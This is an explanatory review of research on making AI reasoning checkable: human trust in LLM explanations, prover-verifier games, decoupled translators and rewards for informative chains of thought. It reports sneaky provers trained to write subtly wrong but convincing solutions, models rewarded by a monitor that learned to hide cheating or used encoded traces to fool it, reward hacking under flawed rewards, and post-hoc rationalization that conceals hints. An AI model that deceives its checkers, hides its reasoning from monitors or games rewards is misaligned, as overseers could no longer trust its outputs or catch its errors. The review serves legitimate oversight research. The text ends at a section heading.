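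An AI that is usually wrong can still help people if they can verify its explanations. In Fok and Weld's example, a person sorts images with 80% accuracy and the AI is right only 10% of the time, but the person can always tell from its explanations when it is right. The person accepts those answers and sorts the remaining images alone, which gives an accuracy of 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.8, or 82%.

Fok and Weld list 29 results from earlier studies. In the five where they judge that the explanation allowed verification, people using the AI did better than either people or the AI alone. In the other 24, no such gain was clearly due to the explanation. However, Fok and Weld sorted the results themselves after the outcomes were known, and whether an explanation "allows verification" is partly a matter of opinion.

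Most of those studies are older than today's language models, which can write a fluent argument for almost anything. In *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026) showed high school graduates DeepSeek-R1's answers to hard science and mathematics problems from an Indian engineering entrance exam. Few participants could solve the problems themselves. Each participant judged eight answers, half of them wrong, and 25 people saw each kind of explanation. The last column below is the difference between the first two.

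| Shown with the answer | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | Difference (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 60.4% | 54.2% | 6.2 |
| Full reasoning trace | 75.0% | 54.0% | 21.0 |
| Summary of the trace | 66.0% | 51.0% | 15.0 |
| Argument for the answer | 74.0% | 58.0% | 16.0 |
| Arguments for and against | 67.7% | 46.9% | 20.8 |

Palod and colleagues' figures don't really support their conclusion that traces and one-sided arguments persuade people whether or not the answer is right, and that only arguments on both sides help people tell the difference. Traces raised acceptance of right answers by nearly 15 points and left acceptance of wrong ones unchanged, so they helped people discriminate about as well as the two-sided arguments did. The two-sided arguments may have made people more cautious, which would be useful when mistakes have serious consequences. But each figure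 rests on only about 100 judgments, so a seven-point difference could easily be chance. With every kind of explanation, people still accepted close to half of the wrong answers or more.

The participants' own ratings are a less ambiguous warning, because feeling that a trace had helped was a poor sign that it had. When participants found a trace helpful, they accepted 86.7% of the answers and judged 55.8% correctly. When they found it unhelpful, they accepted 35.6% and judged 66.7% correctly.

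Lim, Shin and Hong (2026), in *Do Reasoning Representations Help Humans Evaluate LLM Outputs?*, found a similar gap between what people like and what helps them. Fifty people looked for planted errors in GPT-5's reasoning, presented in six formats. The most popular format overall was a plan followed by its execution, but people located the error in only 57.1% of the flawed traces in that format, compared with 95.5% for plain step-by-step reasoning. They also raised fewer false alarms with step-by-step reasoning (7.7% against 19.2%), although that is a difference of only about three people. The planted errors differed between formats, so some may have been harder to spot, and natural mistakes may be harder still.

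Giving people evidence they can inspect looks more promising than giving them further argument. Palod and colleagues cite Kim and colleagues (2025), who found that explanations made people rely more on both right and wrong answers, while links to sources made them rely less on wrong ones. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) describes a fact-checking study by Warren and colleagues in which explanations didn't increase reliance on wrong answers, and participants often used the evidence to recognize explanations that were persuasive but misleading.

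How people use the evidence also matters. *Behavioral Indicators of Overreliance During Interaction with Conversational Language Models* (2026) observed 77 people working with a chatbot that gave them planted misinformation. Those who were least misled tended to read the task carefully at the start, check the chatbot's response and then work more independently, while those who were most misled kept going back to the response. A quotation protects readers only if they have time to look it up. Wen and colleagues' evaluators had the passage in front of them and still accepted invented quotations from it.

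## Can a model be trained to be both correct and easy to check?

An outcome reward does not measure whether anyone can follow a solution, and rewarding a model for a checker's approval can make its wrong answers more convincing. A prover-verifier game is meant to avoid both problems by training the verifier alongside the prover, partly on wrong solutions written to fool the verifier. In the best-known experiment, the game kept solutions easy to check, but the model solved only about 60% of the problems, compared with about 80% for a model trained only for correctness.

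### The original game

*Learning to Give Checkable Answers with Prover-Verifier Games* (Anil, Zhang and colleagues, 2021) introduced the game for yes-or-no questions. The verifier earns a reward for giving the true answer, and the prover earns one whenever the verifier answers "yes", whatever the truth. The order of play matters. If the prover must commit to a strategy first, it does best by sending messages that contain no information. If the verifier sees the question before choosing its strategy, it can choose the right answer and ignore the prover. The game works as intended if the verifier first commits to one rule for all questions. In a small test, the verifier had to tell the color of a plus sign hidden in an image but could look at only part of the image, and the prover learned to send the plus sign's coordinates. The researchers then froze the verifier and trained the prover further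 to deceive it, which almost never worked, whereas a verifier trained only with a cooperative prover was deceived every time.

### Where the term "legibility tax" comes from

In his 2022 essay *Distinguishing three alignment taxes*, Jan Leike defined an alignment tax as any extra cost of aligning an AI system, whether in performance, development or time before release. If an aligned model scores lower on some ability than the unaligned version, the difference is a performance tax. Leike suggested measuring this tax by the extra computing needed to make up the difference. For example, the tax is 100% if the aligned model needs two attempts at every problem to match what the unaligned model achieves in one.

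Leike's essay doesn't mention legibility, but Kirchner and colleagues, whose team at OpenAI included Leike, applied its idea to checkability and called the loss a legibility tax. The essay is useful for judging how much such a tax matters. Leike thought that even a 10% performance tax might be prohibitive for a commercial model, because customers can easily switch to a competitor. For AI systems that do safety research, he thought a tenfold or even hundredfold increase in computing could be acceptable. Some alignment training improves performance, which makes the tax negative.

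### The game for language models

Kirchner and colleagues adapted the game to school mathematics. For a problem *x* and a solution *z*, let *c*(*x*, *z*) be 1 if the final answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. Let *v*(*x*, *z*) be the verifier's estimate, from 0 to 1, of how likely the solution is to be right. A prover π is checkable by the verifier if two conditions hold:

- **Completeness:** for every problem *x*, *c*(*x*, π(*x*)) = *v*(*x*, π(*x*)) = 1.
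- **Soundness:** for every prover π′ in the same family of models and every problem *x*, if *c*(*x*, π′(*x*)) = 0, then *v*(*x*, π′(*x*)) = 0.

Completeness in this form includes correctness, and soundness covers only provers of the same kind.

A single model plays two roles, depending on its prompt. In the helpful role, *h*, it earns rewards for right solutions that convince the verifier. In the sneaky role, *s*, it earns them for wrong solutions that do. The sneaky prompt asks, supposedly as a study aid, for a subtle flaw that changes the answer. The verifier's loss is

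*L*<sub>V</sub> = ½ E[ℓ(*v*(*x*, *h*(*x*)), *c*(*x*, *h*(*x*)))] + ½ E[ℓ(*v*(*x*, *s*(*x*)), *c*(*x*, *s*(*x*)))]

where E is the average over problems and ℓ is a penalty that is zero only when the verifier's estimate matches the truth. The prover's reward is

*R*<sub>P</sub> = ½ E[*r*(*v*(*x*, *h*(*x*)), *c*(*x*, *h*(*x*)))] + ½ E[*r*(*v*(*x*, *s*(*x*)), 1 − *c*(*x*, *s*(*x*)))]

The second input to *r* is 1 if the solution suits the role, meaning it is correct for the helpful role or incorrect for the sneaky role. A solution that suits the role must always get a higher reward than one that doesn't. Among solutions that suit the role, those that the verifier scores higher must get a higher reward.

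### Theorem 1 and the verifier that needs no help

Suppose the verifier commits to a strategy first, anticipating the prover's best response. The two strategies form a Stackelberg equilibrium if neither side can do better by changing its own. Theorem 1 shows that this happens exactly when completeness and soundness hold.

If both conditions hold, the strategies are in equilibrium. The verifier makes no mistakes, the helpful prover has the highest possible reward, and the sneaky prover can't get a wrong solution past the verifier, so nobody gains by changing strategy. Conversely, both conditions hold at any equilibrium because the verifier's loss there is zero. If some wrong solution scored above zero, the sneaky prover would use it, and the verifier's loss would be above zero.

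However, Theorem 1 doesn't guarantee readable reasoning, because it doesn't limit the verifier's ability. Suppose a verifier can work out for itself that Janet makes $18 a day from her eggs, and it accepts any text that ends in 18 and rejects everything else. This verifier is complete and sound, so it satisfies the theorem, but the prover could write pages of gibberish before the answer and still be accepted.

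Kirchner and colleagues state elsewhere in the paper that their verifier can't produce solutions unaided, but they don't make this an assumption of the theorem. Hammond and Adam-Day (2024), in *Neural Interactive Proofs*, include the missing condition in their definition of the game. Their verifier must do much worse with random messages than it could with a prover's help, so it can improve by using what the prover writes.

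A verifier can also be too weak. The proof requires that a perfect verifier exist, but a small model may be unable to judge every solution correctly, however clear the solutions are. The theorem also doesn't guarantee that people can follow the solutions, because a prover and verifier could satisfy it with a private code. Only an experiment can show whether solutions that a small model can check easily are also easy for people to check.

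### From the theorem to a training run

Kirchner and colleagues took a large and a small model from the GPT-4 family and gave both a little extra training on mathematical text, including solutions written by people. In the main experiment, the verifier had used about a thousandth as much computing in its original training as the prover. The researchers added 100,000 problems generated by ChatGPT to GSM8K, then set aside half of the training problems for each model. Each round went as follows:

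1. The initial model and the provers from earlier rounds supplied solutions to the verifier's problems, half of them right and half wrong.
2. A fresh copy of the small model learned to score right solutions above wrong ones.
3. A fresh copy of the large model trained in both roles by reinforcement learning, with rewards based on the new verifier's scores.
4. The new prover's solutions joined the mixture for the next round.

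Only the mixture of solutions changed from round to round. Each new verifier was trained on the tricks that had fooled the previous one, so the sneaky prover had to keep finding new ones.

In practice, the verifier gives each solution a score *V* that can be any number, and it learns from pairs. For a right solution *z*<sup>+</sup> and a wrong one *z*<sup>−</sup>, the main part of its loss is

−ln σ(*V*(*x*, *z*<sup>+</sup>) − *V*(*x*, *z*<sup>−</sup>)), where σ(*u*) = 1/(1 + e<sup>−*u*</sup>)

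This loss is about 0.13 if the right solution scores two points higher than the wrong one, and about 2.13 if it scores two points lower. A small extra penalty on large scores keeps the scores centered near zero.

Kirchner and colleagues tried three rewards for the prover. The main one, signed relative convincingness (SRC), compares each solution's score with the average for a batch of solutions to the same problem. A solution that scores above average gets the difference as its reward if it suits the role, and the negative of the difference if it doesn't. All other solutions get −1. Under the second reward, correctness-gated convincingness (CGC), a solution gets its score if it suits the role and −2 if it doesn't. The third reward is the verifier's score alone, with no roles. They call this version iterative Goodharting, after Goodhart's law that a measure stops being a good one once it becomes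 a target.

The table applies these rewards to four invented solutions to one problem, with the prover in the helpful role for the first two rewards. The average score is zero.

| Final answer | Verifier's score | SRC | CGC | Score alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right | 1.5 | 1.5 | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| Wrong | 0.5 | −0.5 | −2 | 0.5 |
| Right | −0.5 | −1 | −0.5 | −0.5 |
| Wrong | −1.5 | −1 | −2 | −1.5 |

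The SRC reward breaks one of the theorem's rules. The second right solution earns less than the first wrong one because the verifier found it unconvincing. The CGC reward follows the rule but worked worse in practice. Kirchner and colleagues suspect that it drove the two roles into different writing styles, so the verifier could learn to recognize the sneaky style without checking the mathematics. A very small model could tell the two roles apart throughout training with the CGC reward, but with SRC it could do so only in the early rounds and was close to guessing by the last.

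### Right answers that people struggled to judge

For comparison, Kirchner and colleagues trained the same initial model with an outcome reward alone. It reached about 80% accuracy, according to Kim and Lee's summary of the experiment. Its solutions grew longer as it began solving each problem in several ways. Late in training, the solutions were largely unintelligible, although the answers were still right.

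In the main human study, 75 contractors judged solutions from the different models, with 45 seconds for each solution and no calculator or scratch paper. The researchers collected 15,983 judgments and excluded four contractors who did no better than chance. As the outcome-reward training went on, the contractors became slower and less accurate at judging the model's solutions, especially on problems it often got wrong. OpenAI's *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of language model outputs* (2024) reports that their errors nearly doubled.

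The human results have two weaknesses. First, the researchers dropped about a third of the problems in each round because the sampled solutions were all right or all wrong. The problems left for more accurate models may therefore have been harder, which would account for some of the contractors' difficulty. Second, the researchers told contractors to judge the whole solution, but the automatic grader checked only the final answer. A contractor who followed the instructions and rejected a solution for a bad step may have been marked wrong because the final answer was right.

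### What checkability training achieved

Training through the game, which Kirchner and colleagues call checkability training, produced a helpful prover with about 60% accuracy. OpenAI describes this as half the improvement from training for correctness alone, which would put the initial model at about 40%. Over successive rounds, contractors judged the helpful prover's solutions faster and more accurately. By the end, they were as good at judging them as they had been with the initial model's solutions, so the game made the model more accurate without making its solutions harder or easier to check than they were at the start.

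The sneaky prover's mistakes became subtler. In one problem, Aliya is 3, Shawna is three times as old, and Shawna's father is five times as old as Shawna, so he is 45. In the first round, the sneaky prover correctly calculated Shawna's age as 9 but then claimed that 5 × 9 = 36. By the third round, it calculated Shawna's age as 3 × 5 = 15 and her father's as 5 × 15 = 75. All the equations in the third-round solution are true, so the simple arithmetic checker that accepted $82 for Janet's eggs would also accept it.

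The verifiers also became harder to fool. Kirchner and colleagues trained separate sneaky provers to attack them, which generally needed more training to succeed against verifiers from later rounds. After the first round, verifiers with a hundredth of the prover's compute withstood every attack within the limit of 8,000 training steps. Those with a thousandth remained vulnerable until round 4. The attacks covered only a few strategies, so they don't show that the verifiers are sound against every prover in the family.

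Whether better legibility is worth losing 20 points of accuracy depends on how people use the answers. Suppose, as an invented example, that people accept 70% of right solutions and 30% of wrong ones from the model trained for correctness, but 85% of right solutions and 15% of wrong ones from the model trained for checkability.

| Out of 100 problems | Correctness alone | Checkability |
|---|---|---|
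| Right answers | 80 | 60 |
| Right and accepted | 56 | 51 |
| Wrong and accepted | 6 | 6 |

People are half as likely to accept a wrong answer from the checkable model, but it gives twice as many wrong answers, so they accept the same number from either model. At these rates, users would do slightly better with the less legible model. The argument for the game is stronger when a model might be trying to mislead people, because they may accept deliberately misleading answers far more often than honest mistakes.

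### How capable should the verifier be?

Training was stable when the verifier had between 10<sup>−3</sup> and 10<sup>−1.8</sup> times the prover's pretraining compute, or roughly a thousandth to a sixtieth. It failed in different ways outside that range.

| Verifier's compute relative to the prover's | Result |
|---|---|
| 10<sup>−4</sup> | Unstable training, a weak prover and poor legibility |
| 10<sup>−3</sup> to 10<sup>−1.8</sup> | Stable training |
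| Equal | An accurate prover with poor legibility, and a verifier that didn't become more robust |

With the smallest verifier, the prover's solution to the problem about Shawna's father consisted mostly of promises to define useful concepts and ended with an answer of $385. A verifier this weak may be unable to follow even a clear solution.

The result with equal models looks a lot like the loophole in Theorem 1. A verifier that can solve the problems itself barely needs the written reasoning, so training puts little pressure on the prover to keep it readable. Kirchner and colleagues offer another explanation, that a sneaky prover can more easily predict the mistakes of a verifier like itself. They also can't rule out that the training settings were poorly chosen at both extremes. The useful range may well differ for other tasks, since it presumably depends on how hard the problems are for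 each model.

### The flawed pilot study

Before the main study, Kirchner and colleagues ran a pilot in which ten contractors had a minute to judge each solution. The contractors saw solutions from the earliest round first and worked through the later ones over about a month. The researchers warn that the results may be unreliable because the contractors' judgments could have improved with practice or worsened with fatigue.

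Kirchner and colleagues also tested a reward based on the verifier's score alone, which closely resembles ordinary training on a reward model. Over successive rounds, the verifier generally became harder to exploit, but the contractors did not get significantly better at judging the solutions. This fits the view that a prover must be rewarded for being correct as well as convincing. But the pilot had only ten contractors and a confounded order, so it could have missed an improvement. The researchers claim only that they lack evidence of one.

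The pilot is also the only source for a more prominent claim, that people became worse at spotting the sneaky prover's errors as training went on. Practice would normally have made them better, so the decline may be real, but fatigue could also explain it. The main study used only solutions from the helpful prover and the two comparison models, so none of its wrong solutions were written to fool people. The experiment therefore has no reliable measure of how well people resist such solutions, and the evidence for soundness is much weaker for people than for the verifiers.

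### Why was there a tax on easy problems?

Requiring answers to be checkable can in principle reduce accuracy, because some right answers have no justification that the checker can follow. That can hardly explain a 20-point loss on GSM8K, where the problems have short solutions that people wrote and can read. A model could reach 100% while writing every solution in that style. The loss more likely comes from how the researchers trained the model.

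The helpful and sneaky provers were the same model with different prompts, so the two roles may have interfered with each other. The helpful prover's accuracy fell toward the end of each round as the sneaky prover succeeded, and Kirchner and colleagues suggest that the shared model may be responsible. The SRC reward may also have contributed, since it penalizes correct solutions that the verifier scores below average.

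The model also had to use one text both to find the answer and to justify it. False starts and repeated calculations can help a model get the answer right but make the solution harder to check. Kirchner and colleagues accept that their estimate of the tax may therefore be too pessimistic. They suggest letting one model reason freely and training a second to write the justification. The decoupled game is based on this suggestion.

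It is also unclear how much of the legibility came from the game. The researchers could have stopped the correctness-only training early, when the model's solutions were less accurate but easier to read. They say they know of no principled way to choose the stopping point. A fair test would compare the game-trained model with an early-stopped model of the same accuracy. If people could judge both models' solutions equally well, stopping early would have achieved as much as the game.

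The game requires known answers, both to label solutions for the verifier and to decide which solutions suit each role. Since a user who already has the answers doesn't need a verifier, the game's practical value depends on whether the trained models also write checkable solutions to problems whose answers are unknown. Kirchner and colleagues trained on one dataset of fairly standard problems and didn't test this. They also expect difficulty with judgments that are hard to put into words, such as recognizing a face.

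### Does the tax persist?

Kim and Lee also found a legibility tax when they ran their own version of the single-prover game. They used LLaMA-2-7B-chat as the prover and Qwen2-1.5B as the verifier, with an expanded version of GSM8K.

| Model | Accuracy on 1,024 test problems |
|---|---|
| Before training | 9.6% |
| Trained for correctness | 57.0% |
| Trained with the single-prover game | 22.3% |

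The game produced only about a quarter of the improvement that training for correctness did, compared with half in the original experiment. But the replication was rough. Its verifier had about a fifth as many parameters as its prover, which may be outside the range that worked for Kirchner and colleagues, though they measured that range in compute rather than parameters. Kim and Lee suggest that another major cause of the tax may be that their prover had no space to reason before writing its proof. They didn't test the solutions on people.

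Research on harder tasks is more encouraging, but it doesn't repeat the original comparison. In *Outcome Rewards Do Not Guarantee Verifiable or Causally Important Reasoning*, Yu, Tartaglini and colleagues (2026) trained a 3-billion-parameter model on 40 tasks, including geometry, logic puzzles and matrix operations. They removed the answer from each trace and asked a stronger model, GPT-4o-mini, to predict it from what remained, once with the original question and once without. They counted the trace as sufficient if the two predictions agreed.

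An outcome reward made traces less sufficient on 17 of the 40 tasks. On one matrix task, the model became more accurate while its traces shrank to vague plans. It may not have needed the traces, since on tasks where they ended up both insufficient and unimportant to the answer, a model trained to answer directly did about as well.

Yu and colleagues then added the sufficiency score to the outcome reward:

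*r* = *r*<sub>outcome</sub> + α · sufficiency

With α = 1, the traces became more sufficient and accuracy stayed about the same as with the outcome reward alone, so there was no legibility tax on this measure. Sufficiency still improved under a stricter test that also removed restatements of the question, so the model wasn't just copying the question into its trace.

However, sufficiency is a much weaker requirement than checkability. A clear argument for a wrong answer counts as sufficient if GPT-4o-mini reaches the same wrong answer with and without the question. The experiment had no sneaky prover, its checker was stronger than the model being checked, and no people judged the traces. The result shows that a model can learn to write more complete reasoning without losing accuracy, but not that the reasoning makes errors easier to catch.

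In another experiment, on eight tasks where the traces had been especially poor, Yu and colleagues first fine-tuned the model on reasoning written by o3-mini, a stronger model. After reinforcement learning, the sufficiency score was about 0.75 with 512 of these examples and less than 0.1 with none. Accuracy also rose, from about 30% to between 50% and 63% with the larger sets of examples. This is a negative tax, although the examples probably taught the model to solve the problems better as well as write more clearly.

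Hammond and Adam-Day applied the game to code. Their GPT-4o provers discussed Python programs with GPT-4o-mini verifiers, which had to decide whether each program met its specification. Half the programs contained a small inserted bug. In the best versions of the game, the verifier could ask questions, and its verdicts were about 11% more accurate than those of a verifier trained alone. Some of that advantage may come from the training method, because a modified method also made the lone verifier much more accurate. The provers only discussed existing programs, so the experiment can't show whether learning to write checkable code makes a model worse at programming.

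Other researchers have trained models and their checkers together on advanced mathematics. *RL Tango* (2025) does this with models of about 7 billion parameters. *Generative Adversarial Reasoner* (2025) trains a reasoning model against a second model that evaluates its work in short sections, and reports significant gains in accuracy over standard reinforcement learning with a similar amount of compute. So training against a checker need not lower accuracy, even on hard problems. But accuracy doesn't measure whether people would find the solutions easier to judge.

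*DeepSeekMath-V2* (2025) used a verifier to reward a model for writing competition-level proofs. Because the task is to write a proof and not just to find a number, a flawed argument for a right conclusion is a failure even if nobody cares about legibility. When the researchers asked the model to write a proof and assess it in the same response, it tended to call the proof correct even when the separate verifier could easily find flaws. They then trained the model to assess its own proofs by the verifier's standards, so that it would be rewarded for fixing errors before finishing.

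## Does it help to separate solving a problem from justifying the answer?

Part of the legibility tax may come from using one text both to find an answer and to justify it. If so, giving the two jobs to different models should reduce the tax. Kirchner and colleagues suggested this idea, and Kim and Lee tested it in a decoupled prover-verifier game.

### A solver, two translators and a verifier

Separating solving a problem from justifying the answer only makes sense with Kim and Lee's definition of checkability, which leaves correctness out. Under the original definition, a model that rewrites another model's solutions would fail as soon as one of them was wrong.

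The game has four roles:

- The solver writes a solution *s* to problem *x*. The researchers train it for correct answers alone and then freeze it.
- The faithful translator, τ, rewrites *s* to convince the verifier while keeping the solver's answer.
- The sneaky translator, τ′, writes a convincing solution with a wrong answer. It receives the correct answer, *y*, so that it doesn't have to solve the problem just to avoid getting it right.
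- The verifier, *v*, is a smaller model that estimates how likely a translation is to be right.

A single model plays both translators, with different prompts. Let *k* be 1 if a translation keeps the solver's answer and 0 if it doesn't. As before, *c* is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. The translators' reward is

*R*<sub>T</sub> = ½ E[*r*(*v*(*x*, τ(*s*)), *k*(*s*, τ(*s*)))] + ½ E[*r*(*v*(*x*, τ′(*s*, *y*)), 1 − *c*(*x*, τ′(*s*, *y*)))]

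The function *r* follows the same rules as in the original game, so a translation must first suit its role and then convince the verifier. The main difference from the original prover's reward is that *k* replaces *c* in the first half of the formula, so the faithful translator has to agree with the solver even when the solver is wrong.

Kim and Lee prove that the players are in equilibrium exactly when the verifier is complete and sound and the faithful translator always keeps the solver's answer. Their proof largely follows the original one, but adds that a faithful translator that changed an answer could always get a higher reward by keeping it.

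The theorem sets no conditions on the solver, so even if the solver were wrong on every problem, a verifier that rejected everything would satisfy the theorem. The loophole in the original theorem also remains, since a verifier that can solve the problems itself can ignore the translation.

### When the solver is wrong

In the theoretical game, a faithful translator that receives a wrong solution has the same objective as the sneaky one. It must keep the wrong answer, and it gets a higher reward if the verifier accepts it. This is harmless at equilibrium, where the verifier rejects every wrong answer, but real verifiers make mistakes, so training could teach the faithful translator to make wrong answers convincing.

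Kim and Lee therefore use a modified reward in practice. They sample four translations of the same solution and rescale the verifier's scores to have a mean of zero and a standard deviation of one. A translation gets −2 if it changes the solver's answer or scores below average. A translation that keeps the answer and scores above average gets its rescaled score if the solver was right and the negative of that score if the solver was wrong. The scores below are invented, and all four translations keep the solver's answer.

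| Verifier's score | Reward if the solver was right | Reward if the solver was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| 1.4 | 1.4 | −1.4 |
| 0.2 | 0.2 | −0.2 |
| −0.2 | −2 | −2 |
| −1.4 | −2 | −2 |

Changing the sign only partly fixes the problem. When the solver is wrong, the most convincing defense of its answer no longer gets the highest reward, but the least convincing ones still get the lowest. With four translations, no rescaled score can exceed about 1.7, so an above-average defense of a wrong answer always gets a higher reward than a below-average one. As published, the reward still favors defenses that the verifier finds slightly more convincing than average.

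A translator that noticed and corrected the solver's mistake would also get −2. Writing out a solution carefully is a good way to find errors in it, but this system gives up that benefit to keep the two jobs separate.

### Did the tax disappear?

Kim and Lee trained the translators and verifier for eight rounds on school mathematics, using the same small models as in their version of the single-prover game. On the same 1,024 test problems, the decoupled system was right 56.9% of the time, one problem short of the trained solver's 57.0% and far above the single-prover game's 22.3%. The translator kept the solver's answer 99.8% of the time.

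Preserving accuracy is a limited achievement here, because the translator's prompt contains the solver's final answer and an instruction to end with it. A system that wrote nonsense and then gave the solver's answer would also lose no accuracy. Showing that the legibility tax has gone also requires evidence that the translations are easier to check, and that evidence is thin. No people judged the translations. Kim and Lee report that the sneaky translator needed more training to succeed in the second round than in the first, which suggests a more robust verifier, but they don't report how often the final verifier accepted right and wrong solutions. They also observe that the faithful translations generally became shorter and more structured.

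One of their examples shows why a shorter solution may not be easier to check. In the problem, people borrowed 42 books from a library yesterday and three times as many today, for a total of 168. Before training, the faithful translator's wordy solution included the sum 42 + 126 = 168. After eight rounds of training, its solution calculated 126 and then gave the answer as 168 without showing the addition. The trained sneaky translator also calculated 126, but gave that as the answer. The missing addition is the only step that would show a checker which answer is right.

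The comparison with the single-prover game is also uneven. That prover had to start its proof immediately, whereas the solver could use up to 2,048 tokens before the translator wrote anything. A fairer comparison would let a single model reason privately before writing its proof. If that model also reached 57%, developers could use one model to write both the private reasoning and the proof.

The models were also small and old, and current ones find these problems easy. On hard problems, a translator might not be able to work out the missing steps that a checker needs. Generating a second text also takes more computation, so part of the tax may have shifted from accuracy to computation.

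### Justifying an answer after the fact

The main objection to this approach is that the translator writes the justification after the solver has produced an answer. The justification therefore can't be what led to the answer, and it may rest on reasons the solver never used.

Models can write justifications for answers they have already reached. *Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought* (2026) reports that simple probes could read a model's final answer from its internal activity before it had written any reasoning. Altering that activity could change the answer. When steered to a wrong answer, the model sometimes made up false premises and sometimes gave true premises from which the answer didn't follow. Quite often, the premises were false and the inference was invalid. A checker that follows the logic can catch an invalid inference, but it also needs to know the facts to catch a false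 premise.

Text written for the reader can also leave out what influenced the answer. *Lie to Me* (2026) examined whether reasoning models acknowledged hints they had received. About 87.5% of the reasoning traces mentioned the hint, compared with 28.6% of the answer texts that followed. For GPT-OSS-120B, the figures were 93.0% and zero. The researchers counted mentions by searching for keywords, a rough method, but the gap is too large for errors in the search to explain all of it.

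Using a translator completely separates solving a problem from justifying the answer, but even a single trace can include reasoning written after the model has settled on its answer. *When Reasoning Traces Become Performative* (2026) compared the point at which a model internally settled on an answer with the point at which the answer appeared in its trace. Across nine open models and seven sets of problems, the two points often differed, most commonly because the model had already settled on an answer and kept writing.

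A good reply to the objection is that a sound checker works regardless of where an argument came from. Two factors of a number are right if they multiply to give it, even if someone guessed them. Formal mathematics already works this way. *Towards Solving More Challenging IMO Problems via Decoupled Reasoning and Proving* (2025) reports that the best specialized prover at the time struggled to solve 8% of a set of problems directly. It pairs a general model, which does the reasoning, with a separate model that writes the formal proof. *Hilbert* (2025) describes a similar system that breaks a theorem into smaller claims and tries to prove each one directly. If the proof assistant accepts a proof, the system doesn't use its reasoning model to check whether the claim was correct.

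The reply is weaker when the checker makes mistakes. In an invented example, a solver is right 57% of the time, and a checker accepts 90% of right solutions and 5% of wrong ones, so about one accepted answer in 25 is wrong. If a translator makes the wrong solutions more persuasive and the checker accepts 30% of them, one accepted answer in five is wrong, even though the solver's answers haven't changed.

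If the checker can make mistakes, it matters whether the writer would have defended any answer it was given. The solver's own text may contain hesitations, contradictions or an abandoned calculation that would warn the checker of a possible error, and a good translator removes them. Showing the checker both texts would preserve these warnings, but the checker would then have to read the untidy text that the translation was supposed to replace.

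### Rewarding one trace for being informative

Another approach keeps a single trace and rewards it for revealing what the model is about to do. Anwar, Bakker and colleagues (2026), in *Analyzing and Improving Chain-of-Thought Monitorability Through Information Theory*, base the reward on mutual information, which here measures how much the trace reduces uncertainty about the output for someone who has already seen the prompt. They sample 16 traces *z* and outputs *o* for each prompt *x* and estimate the information in trace *i* as

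ln π(*o*<sub>*i*</sub> | *x*, *z*<sub>*i*</sub>) − ln [(1/16) Σ<sub>*k*</sub> π(*o*<sub>*i*</sub> | *x*, *z*<sub>*k*</sub>)]

Suppose an output has a probability of 0.8 after its own trace and 0.05 after each of the other 15. The average over all 16 is about 0.097, so the estimate is ln(0.8/0.097), or about 2.1 nats. If the output has a probability of 0.8 after every trace, the estimate is zero, because its own trace predicts it no better than the others do. The researchers divide the estimate by the output's length, rescale and cap it, and add it to the other rewards.

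They tested this with 7-billion-parameter models and deliberately flawed rewards. In programming, a solution only had to pass the two tests the model could see. In mathematics, any negative number counted as correct. In the third task, translating mathematical statements into a formal language, the result only had to compile, so a trivial statement could earn the reward. Some runs also rewarded the model when a monitor detected no cheating in its trace. The table gives the share of outputs that were actually correct by the end.

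| Reward | Programming | Mathematics | Formal statements |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flawed reward | 3.3% | 0.6% | 13.6% |
| Flawed reward and monitor | 25.4% | 1.4% | 0.6% |
| Flawed reward, monitor and informative traces | 71.2% | 19.0% | 23.3% |
| True correctness | 78.3% | 23.6% | 34.1% |

Rewarding the monitor's approval mostly taught the models to hide their cheating. The monitor's accuracy fell to 28% in programming, 6% in mathematics and below 1% on formal statements. Adding the reward for informative traces raised it to 89%, 94% and 51%. Traces also covered more of the reasoning needed to reach the output, with average scores out of 4 rising from 1.7 to 2.6 in programming and from 1.0 to 2.5 on formal statements, though coverage barely changed in mathematics. Readable traces did not protect against cheating. Readability was almost perfect throughout, and even the models that cheated on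 98% of the formal statements scored 4 out of 4.

Accuracy was 5 to 11 points lower than with training on true correctness. This gap doesn't isolate the legibility tax, because only one of the two training setups used a flawed reward. Anwar and colleagues also combined the informativeness reward with a correct reward. Accuracy could still fall, but careful tuning removed most of the loss.

Anwar and colleagues point out that an informative trace can still be an after-the-fact explanation. A trace can also be informative merely because it contains the output. On the formal statements, 53% of traces included the entire output word for word. The researchers think the models were mostly writing drafts, and deleting the copied text hardly affected the monitor's accuracy.

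A private code is a more serious possibility, because the model being trained also measures how informative its own traces are. In a separate test, the researchers rewarded a 3-billion-parameter model for solving equations while making the monitor predict that it would fail. One of the five runs with the informativeness reward produced heavily encoded traces. These traces had the highest information estimate of all and fooled the monitor, but the model could no longer solve the equations.

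In their later work, Bakker and Anwar train for informativeness in a separate stage, and try to discourage private codes by limiting how far the model can change the output that follows a given trace. To test whether the new traces affected the answers, they gave traces from the retrained model to the original model, which had learned to cheat at programming. The original model then wrote correct programs 47.6% of the time, compared with 12.0% after its own traces. When the retrained model wrote both the trace and the program, the figure was 48.2%, so nearly all of the improvement came from the traces. A translator's justification can't improve an answer in this way, because the answer already exists.

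The training stage had little effect on accuracy when Bakker and Anwar applied it to the original GPT-OSS-120B. With the looser of two limits, accuracy went from 50.4% to 49.6% on graduate-level science questions, from 78.6% to 79.0% on a broad set of exam questions, and from 77.9% to 80.8% on 60 competition mathematics problems. The average trace on the science questions grew from 71 sentences to 115.

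## When does rewarding sound steps make answers more accurate?

Most of the training methods described so far try to make reasoning easier to check without losing accuracy. Rewarding individual steps might actually improve accuracy, because the rewards can indicate which part of a failed solution to change.

### One solution scored both ways

*Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback* (Uesato, Kushman and colleagues, 2022) includes a model's solution that reaches the right answer, 12, through a nonsensical step. The problem is to find how many face masks Tyrion uses in two days if he goes out three times a day and changes his mask twice each time. The table shows how two kinds of reward model would learn to label the solution.

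| Step | Outcome label | Process label |
|---|---|---|
| 3 × 2 = 6 masks every day | Right | Right |
| "There are 2 days in a day", so 6 × 2 = 12 | Right | Wrong |
| Final answer: 12 | Right | Wrong |

Every step in a solution gets the same outcome label, which records only whether the final answer was right. A step's process label records whether the solution is sound up to and including that step, so every step from the first serious mistake onward counts as wrong.

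The difference between outcome and process labels matters more for accuracy when the answer is wrong. In the solution to Janet's problem that claimed 13 − 4 = 8, outcome labels mark the correct first step, 16 − 3 = 13, as wrong, while process labels mark it as correct and identify the next step as the first error.

### Two early comparisons

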